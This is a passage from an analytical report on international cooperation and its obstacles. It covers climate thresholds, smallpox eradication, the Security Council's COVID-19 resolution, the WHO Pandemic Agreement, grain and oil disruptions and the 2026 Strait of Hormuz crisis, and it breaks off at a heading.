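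2. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group has reached 150. One more expensive chip costs €1. It lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes it, and it pays that player 5 cents. The player loses 80 cents.
3. The same chip is worth 20 cents to each of the other nine, so it brings the group €2 in all. Everyone would like the others to contribute it, which is the free-riding problem again.

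The threshold gives a player a strong reason to contribute only if their contribution is likely to decide the outcome. This is unlikely when the threshold could be any of a hundred values, so a narrower range should help. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, again using groups of ten but varying the width of the range. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip is no longer worth its cost to the contributor once the range is wider than about 16. As the range widened, the results changed sharply around that width, from groups often avoiding the loss to almost never avoiding it.

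The players were students with a few dozen euros at stake. They could not impose trade bans on one another, and no opposition party could reverse their pledges, so the experiments don't show how often real governments would succeed. But the reasoning in the numbered steps does not depend on who is playing, and real climate thresholds are still too uncertain to sustain cooperation. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) puts Greenland's threshold anywhere between 0.8°C and 3°C of warming. Governments can agree on a round number such as 1.5°C, but they cannot be sure that disaster starts there.

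Each CFC cut was worth making for the United States whatever other countries did, so the ozone treaty did not depend on scientists knowing exactly how much chlorine would be too much.

### When uncertainty helps agreement

The political scientist Oran Young argued in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989) that states agree more readily when they cannot tell who will gain from a rule. He and others call this a "veil of uncertainty".

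Suppose that under a rule, the leading country in some industry would lose 30 and the trailing country would gain 50. The leader refuses if both countries know which of them will lead, but both accept if each thinks it has an even chance of leading, because each then expects to gain 10 on average. The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game knew they were all in the same position, but they did not know how much effort the group needed. Young's argument applies when states are choosing a general rule that will last long enough for their positions to change, while the experiments apply when states must decide how much to contribute to a common target.

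Nobody knows exactly where the climate thresholds are, and that uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Uncertainty about who would gain or lose from an agreement can help negotiators, but there is little of it in climate talks. Saudi Arabia sells oil and Tuvalu is a few metres above the sea, so both know where their interests lie. There was somewhat more of this helpful uncertainty in the ozone negotiations of 1987, because chemical companies could not be sure who would dominate the market for substitutes, though DuPont had reason to expect that it would do well.

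Even where uncertainty about a treaty's effects helps states agree to it, they may leave once they learn how it affects them. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002. By 2011 its emissions were far above its target, partly because oil production had grown, and to comply it would have had to buy large amounts of emission credits from abroad. Canada gave notice of withdrawal that December and left a year later without penalty.

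## Pandemics: smallpox, COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

### How governments got rid of smallpox

Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. It is the only human disease ever eradicated, and WHO coordinated the campaign. Health workers found the last naturally occurring case in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO's assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

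The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers could still bring the virus back. In 1958 its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, asked the World Health Assembly to start a worldwide eradication campaign and promised 25 million doses of vaccine. The assembly agreed in 1959 but provided very little money. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* puts the cost of vaccinating everyone at risk at nearly $98 million, while spending in the early 1960s was about $500,000 a year. WHO was focused mainly on a malaria campaign, whose poor progress made governments doubt that any disease could be eradicated.

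The United States opposed the plan at first and came to support it partly by chance. President Johnson wanted something to mark the UN's International Cooperation Year in 1965, and officials suggested vaccinating western and central Africa against measles. Donald Henderson, an epidemiologist at the US government's disease-control centre, pointed out that once American aid ended, African governments could not afford measles vaccine, which cost more than a dollar a dose. He and his colleagues proposed targeting smallpox instead. Henderson then ran WHO's intensified programme, which began in January 1967. The United States supplied much of the foreign money, and the Soviet Union gave most of the donated vaccine, eventually more than a billion doses.

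The first smallpox campaigns tried to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of people in the affected countries. In India, officials revaccinated the same schoolchildren to meet their quotas while outbreaks continued in remote villages and slums. Later teams concentrated on finding each case, isolating the patient and vaccinating everyone nearby, which worked even in Ethiopia during a civil war. The approach was possible because the disease infected only people, caused an obvious rash and spread fairly slowly.

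From 1967 to 1979 the smallpox eradication programme cost about $23 million a year. Foreign donors paid $98 million in total and the affected countries $200 million. In 1968 alone, the United States spent $92.8 million, almost as much as all those foreign donations, vaccinating its own people against a disease it no longer had. Nine of them died of complications. Once vaccination stopped, the United States recovered its entire contribution to the programme every 26 days. India had been losing about $700 million a year in economic output to smallpox. Henderson, quoted in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, said most affected countries spent little more on eradication than they already spent on controlling the disease.

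Smallpox could be eradicated only if every country eliminated it, so rich countries had a strong reason to help poor ones. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, calculates that the benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to one, and notes that in theory free riding should not have been a problem. Yet money was hard to find, and he concludes that success was not inevitable. The early years suggest that donors held back because they expected the campaign to fail. Their contributions would be wasted if it failed in any country, but withholding them made failure more likely.

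The voting rule probably helped too. In 1966 the assembly approved the budget for the intensified programme by a margin of two votes. If WHO had required consensus, any government that voted against it could have blocked it.

### The Security Council in 2020

Half a century later, two permanent members of the Security Council argued for months over whether a resolution on COVID-19 could mention WHO. Most of the dates below come from Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020) and *Pandemics and Security* (2020).

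| Date in 2020 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 11 March | WHO declared COVID-19 a pandemic |
| 18 March | Estonia proposed a Council press statement. China and South Africa questioned whether the pandemic was a matter of peace and security |
| 23 March | Secretary-General Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire. At around this time France began talks among the five permanent members |
| End of March | Tunisia circulated a draft among the ten elected members to support the appeal |
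| 2 April | The General Assembly adopted a resolution on COVID-19 that acknowledged WHO's "crucial role", with 188 co-sponsors |
| 9 April | The Council held its first meeting on the pandemic, behind closed doors |
| 14 April | President Trump suspended American funding for WHO |
| 23 April | France and Tunisia presented a joint draft |
| 8 May | The United States rejected a compromise on mentioning WHO |
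| 28 June | France and Tunisia put forward a final draft |
| 1 July | The Council adopted it unanimously as resolution 2532 |

The first dispute was over the name of the virus. The United States wanted the text to say "Wuhan virus", after the Chinese city where doctors had first identified it. France got the United States and China to accept "COVID-19" in April, but by then Trump was accusing WHO of mishandling the pandemic and deferring to China, and American diplomats refused any mention of the agency. China insisted on mentioning it, since the Council had named WHO in earlier resolutions on HIV/AIDS and Ebola. International Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council’s Coronavirus Response* (2020) argues that China also saw a chance to embarrass the United States for abandoning WHO. Other members, including Indonesia, Niger, South Africa and Vietnam, sided with China because they feared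 that leaving WHO out would send a bad signal.

On 7 May France and Tunisia proposed the phrase "specialized health agencies" under a silence procedure, which treats a text as agreed unless a member objects before a deadline. The American mission seemed to accept it on Thursday evening but objected on Friday morning, according to a press summary by KFF, an American health-policy group. A spokesperson said that a text mentioning WHO's work would also have to criticise how WHO and China had handled the pandemic. Gulf Today's *UN council tries again to agree on COVID 19 resolution* (2020) reports that China had accepted the indirect wording. Germany and Estonia offered a shorter draft covering only ceasefires, but it attracted little support.

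The Council eventually resolved the disagreement by writing that it had "considered" the Assembly's resolution of 2 April, which mentions WHO. This allowed the United States to say that the Council had not named the agency, while China could say that the Council had endorsed a text that did.

### What the delay cost

The Council adopted the resolution 100 days after the Secretary-General's appeal. It demanded an end to fighting in every conflict on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. Exceptions included operations against Islamic State, al-Qaida and other groups that the Council lists as terrorist (UN, 2020). The Council also asked the Secretary-General to have peacekeepers help their host countries contain the virus, which many were already doing.

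Hardly anyone stopped fighting. A month later, Crisis Group could find only one armed group, Colombia's National Liberation Army, that had cited the resolution in offering a truce, and the Colombian government rejected the offer.

Early support for the appeal was weaker than it looked, although several armed groups responded warmly in March and April and an earlier resolution might have done better. ACLED, which collects data on political violence, counted 43 countries with at least 50 violent events that year. Its report *Call Unanswered* (2020), published on 13 May, found that armed groups or governments had welcomed the appeal or declared a ceasefire in only ten of them. In Libya, both sides welcomed the idea of a truce and then fought harder. Where violence did fall, ACLED could often find another explanation, such as a prisoner exchange in Ukraine. The three-month delay therefore probably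 caused few deaths, though it did damage the Council's reputation.

The United States used a hidden veto in May, stopping the draft ceasefire resolution without a vote. Some members wanted to force a vote to see whether the United States or China would use its veto, but France and Tunisia declined. World Politics Review's *Is All Hope Lost for a Global Cease-Fire Resolution at the U.N.?* (2020) reports that the other 14 members were ready to support the text. Without the veto, they would have adopted it almost eight weeks earlier.

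Pavone (2021), in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, argues that the United States could not have vetoed this resolution because it was only a recommendation. This is wrong, because the 60 vetoes against new UN members were all vetoes of recommendations. Pavone also thinks the Council should have declared the pandemic a threat to peace, as it did with Ebola in 2014, and threatened sanctions against groups that kept fighting. The Council could legally have done so, but sanctions had not stopped many of these wars before the pandemic, and several permanent members were fighting in them or arming the parties.

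A better Security Council resolution could have done little about the virus itself. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the UN had peacekeepers in Liberia who could move supplies, and the United States was organising an international response that the Council could support. In March 2020, the worst outbreaks were in places such as Italy and Iran, where the UN had hardly any presence, and neither Washington nor Beijing led a global effort.

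### Reporting an outbreak can be costly

WHO's International Health Regulations require governments to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified a heavily mutated form of the COVID-19 virus, which WHO named Omicron. South Africa reported it promptly. Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours almost immediately, and the United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries.

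Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so the variant was already in Europe by then. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for having good laboratories. The loss of flights also made it harder for those laboratories to import the chemicals they needed to study the variant. Governments that imposed the bans replied that they did not yet know how dangerous Omicron was and needed time to give more people booster doses. A ban might give a government a little more time, but it mostly harms people who cannot vote that government out. Under the regulations, travel restrictions should go no further than necessary, but WHO cannot penalise governments that ignore this.

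Suppose reporting an outbreak costs a country 10 units in lost trade and tourism. If it stays silent and a foreign laboratory finds the outbreak anyway, the country loses 15, because it suffers the same losses and nobody trusts its figures afterwards. Silence is then the better choice if the chance of discovery is below two in three. If other governments paid the country 4 in compensation for reporting, reporting would cost only 6, and silence would be better only if the chance of discovery were below two in five. More laboratories abroad would also encourage reporting, because they would raise the chance of discovery.

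### Indonesia's bird flu samples

Countries can also lose by sharing a virus. In the mid-2000s Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, and it sent samples to WHO's network of laboratories. It then learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without its permission. Indonesia expected rich countries to buy the whole supply in a pandemic. It stopped sending samples around the start of 2007, and its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that a country owns the viruses found on its territory.

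Many scientists were alarmed, because laboratories need recent samples to see whether a virus is becoming more dangerous and to update vaccines. Withholding them also put Indonesians at risk. But if Indonesia had kept sharing samples and simply asked for a share of the vaccine, it would have had little to bargain with.

In 2011, WHO's members agreed on a framework for sharing flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Companies that use WHO's flu network pay annually towards the network's costs and pandemic preparation. Vaccine makers that receive samples sign contracts promising WHO part of their production in a pandemic. The framework covers only flu, so no such contracts existed for COVID-19 vaccines.

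### Export limits and COVAX

The World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other medical goods by April 2020. Governments later restricted vaccine exports too. Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia in March 2021. That month India, facing a severe wave of infections, held back exports from the Serum Institute, the world's largest vaccine maker, and did not resume them in quantity until late in the year.

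The Serum Institute was meant to be the main early supplier for COVAX, a scheme that WHO ran with Gavi and CEPI, two international vaccine organisations. COVAX was to buy vaccines for many countries together and give each enough for its most vulnerable people first. Rich countries helped fund it but had already signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often for several times the doses they needed. COVAX raised its money later and had to wait for doses.

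COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. At that point, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three in four in rich countries. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that meeting COVAX's target of vaccinating 20 per cent of people in every country by then would have prevented about 157,000 more deaths. COVAX did much better once supply caught up. When it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories, and the organisations behind it credited it with preventing at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries.

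Free riding explains only part of this, because vaccine doses are not a shared good. A dose given to one person cannot go to another. Vaccinating people abroad slows the spread of new variants, but a government whose hospitals are full will rarely give up doses for that reason. Different voting rules would have made little difference, since no international body had voted to allow the export limits and none could have overturned them.

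### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

At the end of 2021, WHO member states began negotiating a treaty to fix these problems. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the assembly approved the Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, after Slovakia asked for a vote. The full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day.

Countries that join promise, among other things, to:

- strengthen their ability to prevent and detect outbreaks, including diseases that pass from animals to people
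- encourage companies to make vaccines and medicines in more parts of the world and to share technology on mutually agreed terms
- take part in a WHO-coordinated network for getting medical supplies to countries that need them
- keep emergency trade restrictions targeted, proportionate and temporary

Phrases such as "as appropriate" qualify many of these duties, so a government could do very little and still claim to comply. Article 12 is more specific and creates a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), published by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to WHO, quotes the main figures. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would offer WHO "rapid access targeting 20%" of its vaccines, treatments and tests as they were produced. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its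 production and sell the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices.

WHO would get up to 200 million of the first billion doses from participating companies. At two doses per person, that would protect 100 million people, which is just over 1 per cent of humanity but more than all the world's health workers. Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, and a fifth of that would have been more than twice what COVAX delivered that year. How much WHO receives will depend on how many companies take part and whether their governments let them export the doses.

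Under Article 22, nothing in the Pandemic Agreement lets WHO order countries to change their laws, close their borders to travellers, make vaccination compulsory or impose lockdowns. Critics in several countries had claimed that the treaty would let WHO impose lockdowns. The limits on WHO's power protect national sovereignty, but they also leave it unable to force a government to report an outbreak or release doses.

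### The unfinished annex

Negotiators could not agree on how the sharing system would work, so they left the details to an annex due in May 2026, but they missed that deadline. A WHO release that month, reposted as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), confirmed that countries cannot sign and ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, and gave May 2027 as the new target. The ninth round of talks ended in Geneva on 13 November 2026 without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* repeats the May 2027 target, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports plans for three more rounds between January and March.

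Countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and it takes effect 30 days after 60 of them ratify it. WHO's tobacco treaty of 2003 needed only 40 ratifications and took 21 months to come into force. Even if the assembly adopts the annex on time, the Pandemic Agreement may well not take effect before 2029.

Countries disagree mainly over what a company must promise before it can use a pathogen or its genetic sequence. Developing countries want every user to accept binding terms first. Rich countries have argued for anonymous access to sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. If access were anonymous, nobody could tell which companies had used a sequence, so it would be hard to make them share the resulting vaccine.

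Both supporters and opponents of requiring contracts for access to pathogen data can cite COVID-19. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence online, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days, without needing a physical sample. Contracts might have delayed that work. But because the sequence was free to everyone, no company had to promise anything in return, and poor countries waited a year or more for most of their doses.

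Algeria, speaking for the African countries and Egypt, Somalia and Sudan, told the November talks that access and benefits must have equal standing. The African countries have proposed what they call a federated model, in which countries or regions would keep their own samples and data (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). To get access, a manufacturer would have to accept a data agreement with the country or region and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. This would give African governments bargaining power, though a company might have to deal with several regional offices during an emergency. India, speaking for South-East Asia, and Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean, also demanded equal standing. Pakistan's delegate acknowledged the argument that manufacturers might get sequences elsewhere, but replied that countries will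 share more quickly "when they can see what comes back". Indonesia, speaking for a wider group of developing countries, said that no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

Negotiators also disagree about which pathogens the system should cover, including whether to leave out influenza, which already has its own framework. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that they also disagree about which laboratories and databases may take part and about the advisory group that would help oversee the system. He writes for Third World Network, which supports the developing countries' side, but says the September talks were calm and the positions were getting closer.

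### Would a vote finish the annex?

WHO's constitution lets the assembly adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so no country has a formal veto over the annex. The 134 developing countries of the Group of 77 could just about reach that majority if they all voted the same way. They could then adopt strict rules on contracts, but Japan and the European countries, including Switzerland, could decline to ratify the annex. Many of the companies that make advanced vaccines are based in those countries. The companies could still sign contracts with WHO, but they would have less reason to if their governments opposed the system.

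A vote by a coalition for open access without firm promises of vaccines would have a similar weakness, because Indonesia or an African government could stay out and keep its samples. Each side can withhold something the other needs, so a majority cannot bring about the exchange by outvoting the minority. The consensus rule has probably slowed the talks, but countries would still disagree over the terms under another rule.

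Delay is risky for both sides because nobody knows when or where the next pandemic will start. This uncertainty could help them agree, since even a rich country might be the first to find a new virus. But rich countries can be fairly sure that their companies will make the vaccines, and poor countries that they will have to wait for them, so each side knows which rule it would prefer.

### Why the United States left WHO

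Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the World Health Organization in July 2020, and President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It took effect on 22 January 2026, after the one-year notice period that the US Congress set when the country joined in 1948. During that period, the United States also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations.

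Trump's order gave four main reasons. It accused WHO of mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform, giving in to political pressure from its members and demanding unfairly large payments from the United States. It pointed out that China has more than four times the US population but contributes nearly 90 per cent less.

The complaint about the pandemic has some substance. In January 2020 WHO's leaders publicly praised China's openness while officials complained in private that China was holding back data. An independent review panel thought in 2021 that WHO could have declared an international emergency at least a week earlier. But the panel also found that most governments wasted February, after WHO had raised the alarm. WHO's defenders add that it cannot enter a country without permission, and that criticising China openly might have led China to withdraw what little access it had given. China's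 refusal to share early data would be a good argument for giving WHO stronger powers to investigate, which the United States has opposed on grounds of sovereignty. A government can want a more independent WHO without wanting it to have more authority over its own country, but without such powers WHO will always depend on the goodwill of the government where an outbreak begins.

The complaint about money is weaker. WHO's compulsory contributions largely follow the UN's scale, which set the United States' share at 22 per cent and China's at 20 per cent from 2025. Most of the gap between the two countries' payments came from voluntary American grants, many of them for programmes that the United States had chosen, and it could have cut those grants without leaving WHO. The United States left without paying its compulsory contributions for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. WHO reduced its planned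 budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth and cut staff.

The United States still benefits when WHO helps detect and contain outbreaks abroad, so to that extent it is now free riding. Since late 2025 it has also pursued an alternative, signing health-aid agreements directly with a number of African governments and seeking their promises to share information and samples from new outbreaks. If enough of them agree, the United States can get many of the samples it wants without promising WHO any vaccines, and the African countries will have less to offer in the Geneva talks.

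## Grain and oil shocks: states that gain from disruption

Most governments that held back masks and vaccines during COVID-19 were trying to protect their own people, and few made money from the shortage. But some governments earn much of their income from grain or oil, and a shortage raises the price of whatever they can still sell.

### How an exporter can gain

Suppose a country sells 100 units of oil a day at a price of 60 and earns 6,000. A nearby war cuts its sales to 90 units but raises the price to 100, so it now earns 9,000. A peace deal that restored the old price and sales would cost it 3,000 a day. The country would prefer peace only if the other benefits, such as safer borders or relief from sanctions, were worth more than that.

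Whether the country gains depends on how much it can still sell. If it sells 90 units, it gains at any price above about 67. If the war cut its sales to 50, it would gain only at prices above 120, and at 100 it would lose 1,000 a day. Producers therefore tend to gain if they are far from the fighting and lose if their ports are blocked.

The buyers lose more than the exporter gains. They pay 40 more for each of the 90 units, or 3,600 in all, and go without the other ten. They could pay the exporter 3,000 to help restore calm and still be better off. But each buyer would rather let the others pay, and an exporter that collects such a payment has a reason to welcome the next disruption.

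The exporter's gain may also be temporary, because high prices push customers towards other fuels and suppliers. If the disruption lasted a year and customers then bought ten fewer units a day at the old price, the exporter would lose 600 a day and, after five years, would have lost everything it gained. A government that badly needs cash this year may accept that later loss.

### Causing, prolonging and profiting

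A state can cause a disruption, prolong one to win concessions, or earn more from one that others began. Higher earnings alone are weak evidence of obstruction. Norway earned record sums from gas after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but it supported Ukraine and had not wanted the war.

The volatility explanation matters for the UN only if a state that gains from a disruption also obstructs efforts to end it. To show that a state is prolonging a disruption, we need evidence that the state could have shortened it but refused, or demanded something in return. Agreeing on who caused the disruption is often harder, because each side says it was responding to the other.

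### Export bans in the food crisis of 2006–2008

Governments can make a shock much worse without wanting to. World food prices rose quickly from 2006, partly because of poor harvests, expensive oil and the use of crops for fuel. India restricted rice exports in October 2007, and Vietnam and others followed. Importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy, and the world price of rice roughly tripled in about six months.

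A simplified example shows how export bans add to the price:

1. A bad harvest leaves the world ten units short of rice. Each one-point rise in the price cuts world consumption by half a unit, so the price has to rise by 20 points, from 100 to 120.
2. Now suppose that governments representing half of world consumption keep their domestic price at 100. Exporters do this by banning exports, and importers by cutting import taxes. Their people eat as much as before.
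3. The other half of the world has to make the whole cut of ten units. Its consumption falls by only a quarter of a unit for each point, so the world price rises by 40 points, to 140.

When governments restrict exports or cut import taxes to protect their own consumers during a price boom, they push the world price higher. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated the size of this effect in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (2012). They compared domestic with world prices to see how far each government had shielded its market, then calculated the combined effect on the world price. They attributed about 45 per cent of the rise in the price of rice between 2006 and 2008, and almost 30 per cent of the rise for wheat, to these measures. The estimates depend on assumptions about how strongly farmers and consumers respond to prices.

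Governments that banned grain exports did so to keep domestic prices low, whereas an oil exporter restricts supply to raise the price it receives. India's ban meant that its farmers missed out on the high world price. Thailand, the largest rice exporter, kept selling and gained. In spring 2008 its prime minister proposed a cartel of rice-exporting countries but dropped the idea within days.

This is closer to free riding than to profiteering, because every country would be better off if all left trade open, but each is safer if it restricts its own exports. International rules do little to stop it. The World Trade Organization, which is not part of the UN, lets members ban food exports temporarily to relieve critical shortages. In 2020 its members could not reach consensus even on exempting purchases by the World Food Programme, the UN's food-aid agency, because India and a few others objected.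 They agreed to the exemption in June 2022. A majority vote would have brought the exemption in earlier but would not have stopped India from banning exports of non-basmati white rice in July 2023.

### The Black Sea Grain Initiative

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine exported around five million tonnes of grain a month through its Black Sea ports. The Russian navy then blockaded the ports, and Ukraine laid mines to prevent a landing. After months of mediation by the UN and Turkey, both governments accepted the Black Sea Grain Initiative on 22 July. They signed separate copies because Ukraine refused to sign anything with Russia.

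The deal let merchant ships use the ports of Odesa, Chornomorsk and Pivdennyi and follow an agreed corridor through the mined waters. Teams from Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the UN inspected each ship near Istanbul on its way in and out, so Russia could check that none brought weapons to Ukraine. The deal ran for 120 days and renewed automatically unless a party objected. The UN also signed a three-year memorandum with Russia, promising to help it export food and fertiliser despite Western sanctions on its banks and shipping.

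In just under a year, more than a thousand voyages carried almost 33 million tonnes of food, mostly maize and wheat. At about $250 a tonne, the food would be worth some $8 billion to Ukraine. Shipments peaked at 4.2 million tonnes in October 2022 but fell to 1.3 million in May 2023, as inspections slowed and Russia stopped accepting ships bound for Pivdennyi.

The Black Sea Grain Initiative probably lowered food prices, but its effect is easy to exaggerate. The UN's food price index fell by 23 per cent between its peak in March 2022 and June 2023. About half of that fall came before the first ship left Odesa on 1 August 2022, though some of this early fall may have been because traders expected a deal. A record Russian wheat harvest also helped to lower prices. Clearer evidence of the initiative's effect is that Chicago wheat futures fell by nearly 6 per cent on the day it was signed.

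### What Russia wanted for the grain deal

Russia complained that Ukraine's grain was going to rich countries and that the West was not keeping its side of the bargain. Both complaints had some basis. High-income countries received more than two-fifths of the cargo and low-income countries about 3 per cent, and China was the largest single buyer. But grain sold to Spain lowers the price Somalia pays, because both buy on the same world market. The World Food Programme also shipped about 725,000 tonnes through the corridor to countries such as Afghanistan, Ethiopia and Yemen.

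Western sanctions exempted food and fertiliser, but some banks, insurers and shipowners avoided Russian business anyway. Russia asked for five main changes:

- reconnecting its state agricultural bank to SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment messages
- allowing imports of farm machinery and spare parts
- removing obstacles to insuring its cargoes and using foreign ports
- reopening a pipeline that had carried Russian ammonia, used to make fertiliser, to Ukraine's coast
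- releasing the frozen assets of its fertiliser companies

Russia exported a record amount of wheat, around 46 million tonnes, in the 2022–23 season, so the sanctions were not keeping its wheat off the market. In July 2023 Guterres offered to help connect a subsidiary of the agricultural bank to SWIFT, but Russia let the deal lapse on 17 July.

Over the following days Russia bombed Ukraine's ports and destroyed about 60,000 tonnes of grain, according to the Ukrainian government. Wheat futures jumped by more than 8 per cent on 19 July but had fallen below their earlier level by late August. Ukraine then opened its own shipping route along the coasts of Romania and Bulgaria, after its missiles and drones had driven much of the Russian fleet from the western Black Sea. Ships carried more than 40 million tonnes of farm produce along the route in its first year.

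Russia prolonged this disruption to win concessions, which it demanded openly. Higher wheat prices were probably a minor motive, since an extra $20 a tonne would have earned Russia less than $1 billion a year and the rise didn't last. Russia had more to gain from getting the sanctions eased and from depriving Ukraine of export income.

No change to the Security Council's voting rules could have kept Russia in the Black Sea grain deal. The Council had not ordered the deal, and ships could sail only because the Russian navy let them through. While the deal lasted, the UN could help Russia with its exports and provide inspectors whom both sides accepted. After Russia left, Ukraine used military force to reopen the shipping route.

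### The blockade of the Strait of Hormuz

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases. It also attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow channel between Iran and Oman that connects the Persian Gulf to the open sea. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait. Iran closed it to "hostile" shipping but let some other vessels through.

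The Security Council responded fairly quickly, adopting resolution 2817 on 11 March by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. The resolution condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours, called its actions in the strait a threat to international peace and demanded that they stop (Lederer and Amiri, 2026, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*), but Iran did not comply.

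Bahrain, which held an elected seat, then proposed a stronger resolution with support from other Gulf states and Jordan. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes how the text changed over two weeks.

| Version | What states could do about the strait |
| --- | --- |
| First draft, 21 March | Use "all necessary means", including force, under Chapter VII of the Charter, with no time limit |
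| Third revision | The same, without naming Chapter VII |
| Fourth revision | Use force only in the strait and nearby waters, for at least six months |
| Compromise proposed by France | Use "all defensive means necessary" |
| Final draft, 6 April | No authorisation. The Council "strongly encourages" states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships |

Like Russia and China, France broke silence, with support from Greece, because it wanted to limit any authorisation to defence. Britain asked for clearer limits, and three African members secured a reference to the safety of shipping. Bahrain then dropped the authorisation, hoping that Russia and China would abstain, as they had in March.

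On 7 April eleven members voted for the draft, Russia and China voted against, and Colombia and Pakistan abstained. President Trump had set a deadline for that evening and threatened to destroy Iran's bridges and power plants once it passed.

### The reasons Russia and China gave

The Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, pointed to Trump's threats and called the text "a blank check to continue aggressive actions", according to UNIFEED's *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ RESOLUTION* (2026). The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, said the text condemned only one side and ignored the causes of the war, and that others could misinterpret or abuse its language on armed escorts. The Nation's *China and Russia block UN push to protect Hormuz shipping* (2026) reports that the two countries proposed an alternative resolution on de-escalation and a return to diplomacy.

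The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, accused them of siding with a government that was holding the world economy "at gunpoint". He said 80 aid organisations could not get supplies through the strait. Bahrain's foreign minister objected that the Gulf states were not parties to the war and had never wanted to be.

Russia and China had some reason to distrust an open-ended text. In 2011 both abstained on a resolution to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's bombing campaign then helped overthrow the government. But unlike the Libya resolution, Bahrain's final draft did not authorise force. It also urged de-escalation and diplomacy, according to the text in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Gulf-led Security Council Resolution on the Strait of Hormuz*. The complaint that the draft was one-sided is stronger, since it demanded nothing of the two countries that had started the bombing.

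In Voeten's model, a permanent member accepts a compromise when the alternative is that a powerful state acts alone. Russia had little to gain from a compromise here, because the United States could still have bombed Iran that night even if the resolution had passed. By consenting, Russia would have given up its objection without restraining the United States.

Lederer and Amiri doubted that the weakened resolution would have affected the war. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire without the Council, and it took effect the next day.

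### What the Council did afterwards

The ceasefire did not reopen the strait. Talks in Islamabad produced no lasting agreement, and on 13 April the United States began its own blockade of Iranian shipping, according to Guldogan (2026), in *Iran accuses US, Bahrain of pushing ‘politically motivated’ UN resolution*.

On 27 April dozens of countries condemned Iran at a Council debate on maritime security. Liberia's envoy warned of "the creeping normalization of disruption as leverage" (JNS, *UN Security Council decries Iran over Strait of Hormuz blockade*). Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, said Iran needed guarantees against another American and Israeli attack before it could ensure security in the Gulf (Inquirer, *Iran needs ‘credible guarantees’ vs attacks before Gulf can be stable*, 2026). Ten days later he promised to restore normal traffic if the war ended permanently and the United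 States lifted its blockade.

By then the United States and Bahrain had a new draft. It would have required Iran to stop attacking ships, remove its mines, disclose where it had laid them and stop charging tolls. It also called on Iran to cooperate with a humanitarian corridor for aid and fertiliser. The Secretary-General would have reported on compliance within 30 days, and the Council could then have considered sanctions, according to Marine Link. A diplomat told The National that at least 100 countries had agreed by 12 May to co-sponsor the draft (*US delays vote on Strait of Hormuz draft*, 2026). Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told the newspaper that the sponsors seemed more interested in collecting co-sponsors than in making concessions on sanctions. He understood that Russia had made clear it would veto the draft.

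The sponsors postponed the vote, and it does not appear to have taken place. Bahrain's foreign minister returned to New York for an emergency session on 2 July. He said Iran had carried out 808 missile and drone attacks on his country since the war began, killing three civilians and wounding 465, according to Arab News' *Bahrain FM demands Security Council action after Iranian attacks* (2026). Later that month, *Вот ООН что* (Базанов and Костина, 2026), in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, described the diplomatic machinery as still blocked. In September, Russia and China vetoed the panel on Iran sanctions.

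### The strait in early December

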